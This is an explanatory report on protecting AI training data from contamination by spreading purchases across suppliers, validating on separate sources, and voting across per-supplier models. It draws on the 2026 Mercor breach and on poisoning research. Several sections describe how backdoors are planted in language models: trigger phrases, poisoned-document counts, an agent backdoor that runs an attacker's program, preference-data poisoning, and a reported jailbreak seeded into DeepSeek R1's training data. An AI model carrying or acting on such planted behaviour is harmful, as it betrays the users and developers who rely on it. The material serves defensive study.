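# Using Several Data Suppliers and Separate Validation Sources to Limit Training-Data Contamination

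## How AI developers buy data, and how it can be contaminated

AI developers get some of their training data from outside sources. They copy web pages, download public datasets and pay outside firms for custom-written material. Hackers can break into any of these sources, and even data from an honest source can contain mistakes. To limit the harm, a developer can get training data from several suppliers and test the model on data from a supplier that provided none of it. This is meant to prevent one bad supplier from both damaging a model and hiding the damage.

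A supplier here is any party that can alter data before the developer receives it. Suppliers include data vendors, labelling firms, publishers of free datasets, and website owners, who can edit a page the day before the developer's software copies it, even if they have never heard of the developer. A supplier is compromised if it delivers contaminated data, whether through an attack, dishonesty or error. The letter p stands for the probability that a given supplier is compromised in a given period.

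### Training data and validation data

A model is a very large set of numbers. During training, a program shows the model an example, measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the gap. The program repeats this across the whole training set. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, gives the example of a model that has to tell whether a photo contains a cat. The training data might include cats, dogs, airplanes, coffee machines, and cats sitting on coffee machines. Without being given a rule, the model learns what a cat looks like from the photos and their labels, so anyone who can change the photos or labels can change what it learns. Security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, including the US National Security Agency, make the same point in their joint guidance, *AI Data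 Security* (2025).

Validation data is data that the developer keeps out of training. A model can score perfectly on photos it was trained on by memorising them, so only unseen photos give a fair estimate of how it will perform in use. Many practitioners keep two such sets, one for choosing between versions of a model and another, called test data, for the final evaluation. Both count as validation data here unless the difference matters. A developer uses these scores to decide which version to keep and whether to release it, so bad validation data can lead it to release the wrong model even when the training data is clean.

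### What suppliers sell

The simplest product is the label, which a worker attaches to a photo or a sentence to identify it correctly. Chatbots created a market for more elaborate data. For expert answers, a worker writes a question that a user might ask and the reply an ideal assistant would give, often with criteria for grading other replies. For preference comparisons, a worker reads two replies from a model and picks the better one. The developer then trains the model towards the kind of reply people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppliers now also sell practice tasks for agents, which are models that carry out work in software. The supplier builds a replica of a program, such as an accounting program, sets a job to do in it, and provides a way to score the result.

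凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article on data workers, attributes the demand for experts to the lack of automatic tests for some kinds of work. A computer can check whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down criteria for good work. A model trained against those criteria learns to satisfy them, including any that are wrong.

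Mercor, a San Francisco company that started in 2023 as a recruiting tool, is now one of the large data sellers. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. These figures come from 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a digest of reporting by The Information. The same article describes three rivals: Scale AI, which leads the field; Surge AI, which concentrates on preference data; and Handshake AI, which finds its experts through academic networks. Mercor has also moved into practice tasks by buying Deeptune, whose team spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to work in. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), described the purchase in November in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire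 economy*, which also announced the company's $20 billion valuation.

Mercor also sells evaluations, which test how well a model does a job. Foody presents it as an advantage that AI labs and other corporate customers all use the same expert network and evaluation methods. That may be a commercial advantage, but a developer that buys its training data and its tests from Mercor has one supplier for both. According to 茄子, Scale, Surge and Handshake also offer both.

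Large developers already spread their purchases across suppliers to some degree. OpenAI wound down its work with Scale in June 2025, days after Meta had invested billions of dollars in the firm. A spokesperson said that Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startups Meta deal* (2025). OpenAI must therefore have had other sources, though this doesn't show why it used them.

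### From the worker to the model

The 凤凰网 article centres on a former freelance journalist who goes by the pseudonym Katya. She joined a Mercor project on which several hundred people were writing sample questions for a chatbot, then ideal answers, then detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and reviewers then checked the results. Managers called the buyer only "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training or for what purpose.

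Between Katya's keyboard and a finished model, a dataset like this one could change for the worse at any of these points:

1. The writer gets an answer wrong, pastes in text from another chatbot, or plants something on purpose.
2. The person who drafts the project's instructions makes a mistake, and hundreds of writers repeat it.
3. A reviewer turns a right answer into a wrong one. Reviewers handle the work of many writers, so a bad one can do more damage than a bad writer.
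4. An intruder edits the data while it sits in the supplier's systems. Mercor's projects can involve ordinary office tools such as Slack, Airtable and Notion, as TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* notes, and a stolen login to a tool of that sort may allow editing as well as reading.
5. Someone swaps or corrupts the file on its way to the developer.
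6. The developer's own staff filter, reformat and store the data, and a software bug or a hostile employee alters it there.

The developer then trains a model on the data. If other developers build their own models on that model, theirs may inherit its faults, according to the NSA guidance.

Good tools exist for the fifth point and for part of the fourth and sixth. The agencies recommend cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes, and digital signatures, which tie a version of the file to whoever signed it. These don't help when a writer gives a wrong answer, by mistake or on purpose, because the supplier signs the wrong answers along with the right ones. Sherman similarly says that access controls and encryption protect data against theft but are the wrong remedy for poisoned training data, which requires ways of filtering the data itself.

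The choice of supplier affects the risk at the first five points but not at the sixth, where an intruder in the developer's own storage can reach every supplier's data at once. Some customers shorten the data's path by having a supplier's experts work on the customer's own platform. This removes most of the risk at the fourth and fifth points, but the experts themselves could still contaminate the data.

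### Kinds of contamination

Contamination is any fault in supplied data, whether deliberate or accidental, that makes a model worse or makes it look better than it is. The examples below are invented, and most of them continue the one about Sherman's cats.

Contamination commonly comes from accidental errors. For example, a labelling firm might tell its workers to mark "photos of cats", and one team might think this only means photos in which a cat is the main subject. They would then label a photo of a coffee machine with a cat on it "no cat". A model trained on their labels will tend to miss cats in the background. If the same team also labels the validation photos, the model will still score well, because the validation labels contain the same mistake.

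Leakage happens when validation items also appear in the training data. For example, a supplier might put 100 of the 500 questions in a validation set into the training set too. A model that answers 60% of unseen questions correctly, but has memorised the leaked ones, will get all 100 of those right and 240 of the other 400, for a score of 68%. The leak may not make the model any worse, but the developer will overestimate its accuracy by eight percentage points. A supplier that fills orders for training and validation data from the same stock of questions can cause leakage without anyone noticing.

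Data poisoning is the deliberate contamination of training data to change a model's behaviour. An attacker may want to make the model worse in general. For a model that recognises cats, randomly flipping a large share of the labels can do this. Or the attacker may want to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, the attacker leaves the ordinary photos unchanged and adds some pictures of cats with a small yellow square in the corner, labelled "no cat". The trained model then recognises cats normally unless the picture contains a yellow square. In a model that writes code, the trigger might be a phrase in the request, and the planted behaviour might be adding a security hole to the program.

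Sabotage that does real damage lowers the model's score on any clean and suitable set of validation photos. A backdoor can leave that score unchanged, because clean photos don't contain the yellow squares that trigger it. The attacker may also need only a small number of poisoned examples to create one.

### The Mercor breach of 2026

In March 2026 intruders got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source library that gives programs a single interface to many AI services. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's makers ran as part of their release process. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, say they believe the scanner had access to the passwords for publishing new versions because every step of the process shared one environment. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site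 from which programmers install Python software. The versions stayed up for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The added code searched a machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to the attackers.

Malware spread through LiteLLM let an intruder into some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March, and the intruder downloaded data, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) to the experts affected. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that the company confirmed the incident publicly around the start of April and described itself as one of thousands of firms hit through LiteLLM. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks such attacks, called Mercor the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim of the campaign.

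An extortion gang, Lapsus$, then claimed to hold as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. The data supposedly included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the gang's claim.

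Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely after a data breach. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, attributes the alarm to the risk that a thief had learned trade secrets about how Meta and its competitors select and label their data. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

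Accounts differ on whether Meta kept working with Mercor after the breach. By July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) described Meta as a customer that Mercor had lost because of the breach, and teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta said it had ended the relationship after a security review. Yet Mercor (2026) said in its closing statement of 25 June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's version unless Mercor was not counting Meta.

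These accounts describe stolen data, and none reports that anyone found altered training data at Mercor or at a customer. After an investigation with Google's security firm Mandiant and others, Mercor said in its closing statement that the impact on customer information was "very limited" because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. The statement does not mention tampering. The malware's known purpose was to steal credentials, but a database password often lets its holder change data as well as read it, and the intruder had access for most of a week.

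The lack of any mention of tampering is only mildly reassuring. Thieves who want a ransom advertise what they took, as Lapsus$ did, but someone who had changed a few hundred answers would have good reason to say nothing. The breach is good evidence that a leading supplier can lose control of its systems and that one shared tool can expose many companies at once, but it is not a case of poisoning.

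### The two precautions

A developer can get a model's training data from two or more suppliers. It can then mix the data into one training set (pooling) or keep each supplier's data separate to limit, compare or remove its influence (partition by supplier).

Separate validation means that the developer takes its validation data from a supplier that provided none of the model's training data.

A developer can use several data suppliers without a separate validation source, or a separate validation source without several suppliers. One that buys all its cat photos from vendor A and tests the model on photos from vendor B has separate validation but only one training supplier. If A is compromised, the faults may run through the entire training set, but A has had no chance to tamper with the test photos. Another developer buys equal amounts from A, B, C and D and holds back a tenth of each delivery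 for testing, so it has four suppliers but no separate validation. If only A is compromised, three quarters of the training photos are clean, but a quarter of the test photos also come from A.

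## Mixing data from several suppliers into one training set

The simplest way to use several suppliers is to pool their data into one training set. Each supplier then provides a smaller part of the data, so a bad one should do less damage. If one firm labels all of a developer's cat photos and misunderstands the instructions, the mistake can affect every label. If five firms each label a fifth of the photos and one misunderstands, its mistake can affect at most 20% of the labels.

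### Official advice

The idea comes from supply-chain security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells organisations to "employ a diverse set of sources" for whichever components and services they choose to list. This is control SR-3(1) in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. NIST reasons that diversity makes attackers less likely to identify and target the supply chain, and reduces the impact if they succeed (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SR-3(1) Diverse Supply Base*). However, according to CSF Tools' *SR-3*, the control is not in any of NIST's baselines, the standard sets of controls it recommends for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

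NIST's argument is about systems and their components, and it applies only partly to training data. If an organisation buys half its routers from one maker and half from another, a flaw in one brand leaves the other half working. Pooled data all goes into one model, so there is no unaffected half. NIST also says a second supplier helps when the first can't deliver, which applies to data too. For example, OpenAI had other sources when it stopped using Scale AI.

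In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends getting data from "trusted and reputable providers where possible" and describes avoiding unknown sources as simple but effective. It doesn't limit the number of suppliers, so a developer with five reputable ones would be following both agencies' advice. In practice, though, the Australian advice favours a short list of suppliers, because a developer can only vet so many firms properly. The agency also suggests training separate models on different datasets and comparing them, which is an alternative to pooling the data.

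OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, notes in *Development-time threats* that when several organisations build a model together, spreading the training data among them can reduce some risks but also gives attackers more places to poison the data. One such arrangement is federated learning, in which each organisation trains on its own data and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server. OWASP says this makes it less likely that all the data leaks but more likely that some of it does. Similarly, pooling data from several suppliers makes it less likely that all the data is contaminated but more likely that some of it is.

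### How the odds change

Suppose each supplier independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, and all suppliers deliver the same amount of data. For simplicity, assume that all data from a compromised supplier is contaminated.

If each supplier has a 5% chance of delivering only bad data, the expected contaminated share of a training set from one supplier is 5%. With five suppliers each providing a fifth of the data, each adds 1% on average, so the total is still 5%. For n suppliers, the expected share is n × p × 1/n = p, where p is each supplier's chance of being bad. Pooling therefore doesn't reduce the average amount of bad data, but it makes a large amount less likely and a small amount more likely.

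If each of n suppliers independently has a probability p of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For five suppliers and p = 5%, this is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. The chance that three or more of the five are compromised is only about 0.12%.

| Number of equal suppliers | Expected contaminated share | Chance of at least one compromised supplier | Chance that more than half are compromised |
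|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 14.3% | 0.73% |
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% | 0.12% |
| 9 | 5% | 37.0% | 0.003% |

Whether pooling data from several suppliers is a good idea depends on how much bad data it takes to damage a model. If contamination does harm only when it makes up most of the data, going from one supplier to five cuts the risk by a factor of about 40. If one compromised supplier is enough, the same change makes harm more than four times as likely.

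### Damage that grows with the share of bad data

How much a model's general quality drops depends on the share of its training text that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained small language models on partly corrupted text and compared them with otherwise identical models trained on clean text. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C × εᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share and C is a constant. The exponent a varied with the model's size and how long it had trained.

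If a is 1, damage is proportional to the corrupted share, and pooling leaves the expected damage unchanged. If a is above 1, doubling the share more than doubles the damage, so frequent small contaminations do less harm overall than rare large ones, and pooling reduces the expected damage. If a is below 1, the first bit of bad data does most of the harm, and pooling increases the expected damage. Suppose p is 5%, any compromised supplier corrupts the same fraction of what it delivers, and the formula holds throughout. Moving from one supplier to five then roughly halves the expected damage if a is 1.5 and roughly doubles it if a is 0.5.

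Halder and colleagues report that the exponent is near 1 early in training, then falls towards 0 in smaller language models and rises above 1 in larger ones. That would make pooling more promising for large models, but the experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones.

The paper also presents a simplified mathematical model in which the exponent depends on how much clean data there is for each thing to be learned. One bad example can ruin what the model learns from a few clean ones, but many clean examples outweigh it. The proof applies only to the simplified model, and its connection to real language models is a hypothesis. If the connection holds, pooling should protect common subjects better than rare ones. A developer with 50 examples of an unusual tax rule, 10 of them wrong, may not get much help from the 40 correct ones.

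### Backdoors that need a few hundred documents

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack by the percentage of the training data it needed. On that view, a large dataset would be hard to poison, because an attacker would have to supply an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents.

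The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Larger models got proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

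The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues got a similar result when they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

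A plausible reason is that the clean documents don't contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

Pooling does little to prevent this attack, because even a minor supplier can provide far more than the 250 documents needed to plant the backdoor. In a dataset of 100 million documents, a supplier that provides 0.1% delivers 100,000 documents and would need to tamper with only one in every 400. To limit each supplier to 250 documents, the developer would have to divide the dataset equally among 400,000 suppliers, and at p = 5% about 20,000 of those would be compromised.

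Teaching a model to output gibberish is easy and not very useful to an attacker. Anthropic, which took part in the study, restricts the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

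Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour, downloading and running a program from the attacker's website, and included the later stages of training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands into a computer.

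In one version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if it issued the malicious command at least once. The largest model succeeded on 92.7% of requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. Another trigger, a rare string of symbols hidden in material the agent reads, worked for only about 10% of requests in the largest model.

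The amount of poison mattered more here than it had for gibberish. Hu and colleagues repeated a run of the rare-string attack with less poison. The original run poisoned 0.1% of the data, and the attack worked on 20% of requests. With 0.01%, it worked on 0.8%, and with 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, it worked on 1.4%. The last two results come from single training runs, and the researchers attributed the higher rate with less poison to noise. A complicated behaviour can therefore need many more than 250 poisoned documents to work reliably, though 2,500 did have a small effect that survived all the clean training.

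Even so, a large vendor could poison the required 0.1% of the data without much difficulty. If five suppliers each provide a fifth of the text, one of them can reach 0.1% of the total by poisoning one in every 200 of its documents. Dilution would stop the owner of a small website, whose entire contribution is far below 0.1%.

The amount of poison needed also depends on how well the attacker writes it. In the file-path experiment, poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update, produced the 92.7% success rate. The same amount of poison written as sample conversations had a success rate of 3.2%. So when an attack fails with a given number of documents, a better one with the same number might still succeed.

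*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) also reports a case outside the laboratory. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator reportedly put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used to train its R1 model, and the text gave users a way around the model's safety restrictions. If so, one person was able to compromise the model by controlling a tiny share of its training data.

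### Fine-tuning and preference data

Much of what developers buy from data vendors goes into post-training, where datasets are smaller. Fine-tuning on example answers seems to follow the same rule as pretraining. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) also describes tens of poisoned examples as often enough.

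Preference comparisons are harder to poison. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the comparisons. The older method, known as PPO after its training algorithm, first trains a second model to score replies and then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. In a small model, an attacker could create a fully working backdoor under DPO by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in 2% of the comparisons, but swapping 5% was not enough under PPO.

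Other results also suggest that an attacker must poison a sizeable share of preference data to succeed. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which attacks on preference data failed when less than about 5% of it was poisoned. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a DPO experiment in which 10% of the pairs favoured replies critical of AI. After training, the models preferred the attacker's reply on nearly all of those pairs, but the poisoning had a limited effect on their answers to new questions.

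Pooling could work under these conditions, but only with many suppliers. If all suppliers contribute equally, a developer needs more than 20 to keep each one's share below 5% of the comparisons, and more than 50 to keep it below 2%. With five, a single bad supplier can poison 5% of the total by corrupting a quarter of its own work, although tampering on that scale should be easier to notice.

Sanderson and colleagues also found that attacks on different training stages can reinforce each other. Their fine-tuning set included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of these (90 examples) created a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time, but clean preference training then suppressed it almost completely. When the attacker poisoned both stages with the same trigger, 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) and at most 1% of the preference comparisons were enough for a success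 rate near 100% with DPO. With PPO, poisoning both stages worked even though poisoning either one alone had little effect.

A developer that trains with PPO may get more protection from a second supplier by buying all its example answers from one firm and all its comparisons from the other than by pooling data from both. In the PPO experiment, the attacker had to poison both the answers and the comparisons. If each firm independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 0.25%, and the same attacker would have to be behind both compromises. Buying both products from one firm leaves the chance at 5%. The protection is weaker with DPO, because poisoned comparisons alone can be enough, and it is untested against an attacker who adapts to it.

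### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which adding clean data creates a backdoor, contrary to the assumption behind pooling that clean data is at worst useless. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists to the training set that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when a request mentioned Michael. It answered everyone else in English.

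A habit can transfer through lists of numbers when both models start from the same original, but the strengthening effect is more general. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled digits of other kinds. When they put the patch on those other digits, the classifier classified 9.8% of them as sevens. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised that share to 60.5%.

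Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. Every request for numbers in the first dataset mentions Michael, so the training can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the task. It mostly ties the German to the task, and nothing shows up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task without the name show that the name is what makes the difference. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, as a fraction of the full effect:

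L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c reflect how readily the model ties the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 76%, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it unchanged.

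A developer who orders the same kind of work from several vendors gets closely matching data. In a version of the German experiment with a fixed total of 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the data was poisoned, which is roughly the share one bad supplier out of three would provide. A vendor's own formatting might serve as the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, but they haven't tested this.

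Because of this effect, testing a new vendor's data separately can also miss problems. A developer might train a small model on a sample from the vendor, find nothing wrong, and add the vendor's data to the pool, where it could be harmful in combination with the other data.

It is too early to say how often this would happen in practice, because the researchers built the poisoned data themselves, tested only fine-tuning, and used language models with at most 8 billion parameters. Clean data can also weaken a poison. In earlier work they cite, 25% clean data nearly stopped a hidden preference from passing between models.

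### More suppliers or safer ones

A developer worried mainly about honest mistakes has a good reason to pool data from several suppliers. A misread instruction is likely to affect one firm's work, and correct examples from the others can outweigh it. If the main worry is backdoors, how safe each supplier is matters more than how many there are. Using five suppliers is as safe as using one with a 5% chance of being compromised only if each of the five has about a 1% chance. If the five are fairly careful firms with a 2% chance each, the chance that at least one is compromised is 9.6%.

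The real odds may be worse than this, because a developer usually hires the firms it trusts most first, so the fourth and fifth are likely to be riskier. An attacker targeting a particular developer can also look for its weakest supplier, whereas the calculation treats compromises as random. NIST's hope that diversity makes a supply chain harder to target assumes that attackers don't know who the suppliers are or can't easily switch between them, but data vendors often advertise their customers.

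The developer doesn't have this choice for text copied from the web. That text already comes from millions of suppliers, and the developer can't vet most of them, so it has to assume that some are compromised.

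## Keeping each supplier's data separate and combining the results

If a developer trains one model on pooled data, a backdoor from any supplier can end up in that model. Keeping each supplier's data separate can let the honest suppliers overrule the others. The simplest way to do this is to train one model on each supplier's data and have the models vote.

### Training one model per supplier

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, worked out what such a vote guarantees. Their method is for classifiers, which are models that choose an answer from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "no cat":

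1. Divide the training set into parts, with each example in exactly one part.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Show each new input to all the models and return the most common answer, using a fixed rule to break ties.

Suppose a developer buys cat photos from nine suppliers and trains nine models, one on each supplier's data. Shown a new photo, seven models answer "cat" and two answer "no cat", so the majority answer is "cat". At worst, a compromised supplier can control the answer of the model trained on its data, but it can't influence the other eight. Each model that switches from "cat" to "no cat" narrows the gap by two votes. Two compromised suppliers could therefore change the vote from 7–2 to 5–4, which would leave the majority answer as "cat", while three could change it to 4–5, which would make it "no cat".

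In general, if the winning answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂, then k compromised suppliers can't change the result as long as

V₁ − V₂ > 2k

A unanimous vote of nine withstands four compromised suppliers, and a 5–4 vote withstands none.

In practice the developer sees the votes after any attack has already happened, but can use the same arithmetic to work out how the vote would have gone without one. If the vote is 7–2 for "cat" and at most two suppliers are compromised, a majority of nine models trained on clean data would also have answered "cat". That doesn't prove the photo shows a cat, because models trained on clean data can be wrong too.

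The guarantee holds for each input separately and for any kind or amount of contamination, which makes it useful against backdoors. If one supplier has taught its model to answer "no cat" whenever a yellow square appears in the corner, the supplier gains only one of the nine votes on those photos, even if the developer doesn't know about the square.

If each of the nine suppliers independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, there is about a 0.8% chance that three or more are. With pooling, one compromised supplier may be enough to plant a backdoor, and there is a 37% chance of at least one. Even three compromised suppliers would overturn a 7–2 vote only if they all pushed "no cat" on the same photo, which unrelated mistakes would seldom do.

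### Why the split must follow suppliers

Levine and Feizi divided their data using a number computed from each image, in practice the sum of its pixel values, rather than by supplier. Their guarantee is therefore expressed as a number of poisoned examples. Adding or deleting an image affects one part of the data, while altering an image can affect two, because the new version may be assigned to a different part from the original.

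OWASP recommends a similar defence, which it calls a model ensemble. The developer splits the training set at random, trains a model on each part, and ignores any model whose output deviates from the others. OWASP warns that the defence weakens as the number of poisoned samples grows.

A random split can protect against someone who controls only a few examples, such as the owner of a small website, but it is much weaker against a supplier. In the pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. A random split into nine parts would put about 28 of them in each. The split would then guarantee no protection, because the guarantee assumes that even one bad example can change a model's vote, and all nine models would have been trained on some.

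Twenty-eight poisoned documents per part might be too few, since the same attack failed with 100. But the supplier can send nine times as many, which puts about 250 in every part. If it provides a ninth of a dataset of 100 million documents, it would need to poison only one in every 5,000 of its own. With a split by supplier, its documents all stay in one part and affect only one vote, even if all 11 million are poisoned.

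Splitting one supplier's data into ten parts doesn't make the system any safer, because it gives that supplier ten votes. With two suppliers, a developer can see that their models disagree but has no majority to decide between them, so it takes at least three suppliers to outvote one.

### The cost of learning from less data

Each model in the vote sees only part of the data, so it is less accurate than a model trained on everything. Voting makes up for some of this. Levine and Feizi tested their method on handwritten digits, small photos of ten kinds of object, and German traffic signs:

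| Task | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned examples withstood on at least half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Objects | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Objects | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Splitting the data into more parts gives an attacker more votes to overturn, but it also makes each model less accurate. Less accurate models disagree more, which narrows the gap in votes between the top two answers. For objects and traffic signs, the larger number of parts gave both lower accuracy and weaker protection. With nine suppliers, each model would see over five times as much data as with 50 parts, so the loss in accuracy should be smaller.

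*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that a cleverer voting scheme could not improve protection much. If its conjecture is correct, Levine and Feizi's method and an extension called Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that the models in the vote need as little data as possible to learn.

The loss nearly disappears if suppliers can tamper only with labels. In a second version of the method, every model learns the general look of the images from the whole unlabelled collection, then uses only the labels from its own part. For the object photos, the vote was 90.9% accurate with 50 parts and 89.0% with 1,000. With 1,000 parts, the vote on at least half of the test images withstood 392 changed training labels.

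This suits a developer that already has trusted photos and pays outside firms to label them. The developer can give each of nine firms a ninth of the photos to label and still train all nine models on the full set of images.

### What is possible in theory

Besides voting, one way to use supplier identity is to compare the suppliers' datasets and then produce a single estimate or model. Theorists have worked out how well any such method could do.

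Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, studied how to estimate frequencies, such as how often people mean each of several words when they type a particular misspelling. Many phone users each contribute a batch of k examples. A fraction ε of the users are malicious and can see everyone else's data before sending anything they like. Each honest user's true frequencies can differ from the overall ones by up to η.

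They proved that a method exists whose error is at most a constant times

η + ε/√k

They also proved that no method can guarantee an error below 2η + ε/√(2k), even with infinitely many users.

The factor of √k comes from knowing which examples came from the same user. If the developer mixed all the examples together, malicious users could shift the estimate by an amount proportional to ε. With 10,000 examples per user and no variation among honest users, keeping the batches separate makes the achievable error about 100 times smaller. Roughly, large honest batches all have similar frequencies, so a malicious user can't change a batch's frequencies much without making it stand out. Collecting more data per user reduces the error further, but adding more users alone won't bring it to zero.

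The proof that this error is achievable assumes that fewer than one user in 900 is malicious, although Qiao and Valiant say this limit can be relaxed slightly. It also requires a very large number of batches. The result therefore suits thousands of individual contributors better than nine vendors, where one bad vendor is 11% of the total.

In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) studied a setting closer to buying from vendors. A few suppliers each provide m examples, and fewer than half of the suppliers are corrupt. The attacker can see all the data and knows the training method. Honest suppliers all draw their examples from the same distribution, so their mixes of inputs and labels differ only by chance.

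Their method measures the distance between two datasets by finding the candidate model whose error rate differs most between them. It keeps a supplier's data if that data is close to the data of at least half of the other suppliers, then trains one model on everything it kept. Because fewer than half of the suppliers are corrupt, any data it keeps must be close to at least one honest supplier's data, and so can't do much harm.

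As m grows, the model's error approaches the best possible, even though the corrupt suppliers are still there. The excess error shrinks roughly as

1/√(hm) + α/√m

where h is the number of honest suppliers and α is the fraction that are corrupt. With eight honest suppliers out of nine, this is about 0.46/√m, compared with 1/√m for a single clean supplier. Ignoring the constants, a developer does better with nine suppliers, one of them malicious, than with one that is certainly honest.

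Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that pooling the data first loses this advantage. For any method that begins by merging the data, there is a task and an attack that push the error above α/(8(1 − α)) with probability above 5%, however much data each supplier provides. If one supplier in nine is corrupt, this threshold is about 1.6%, on a task where a perfect score is possible.

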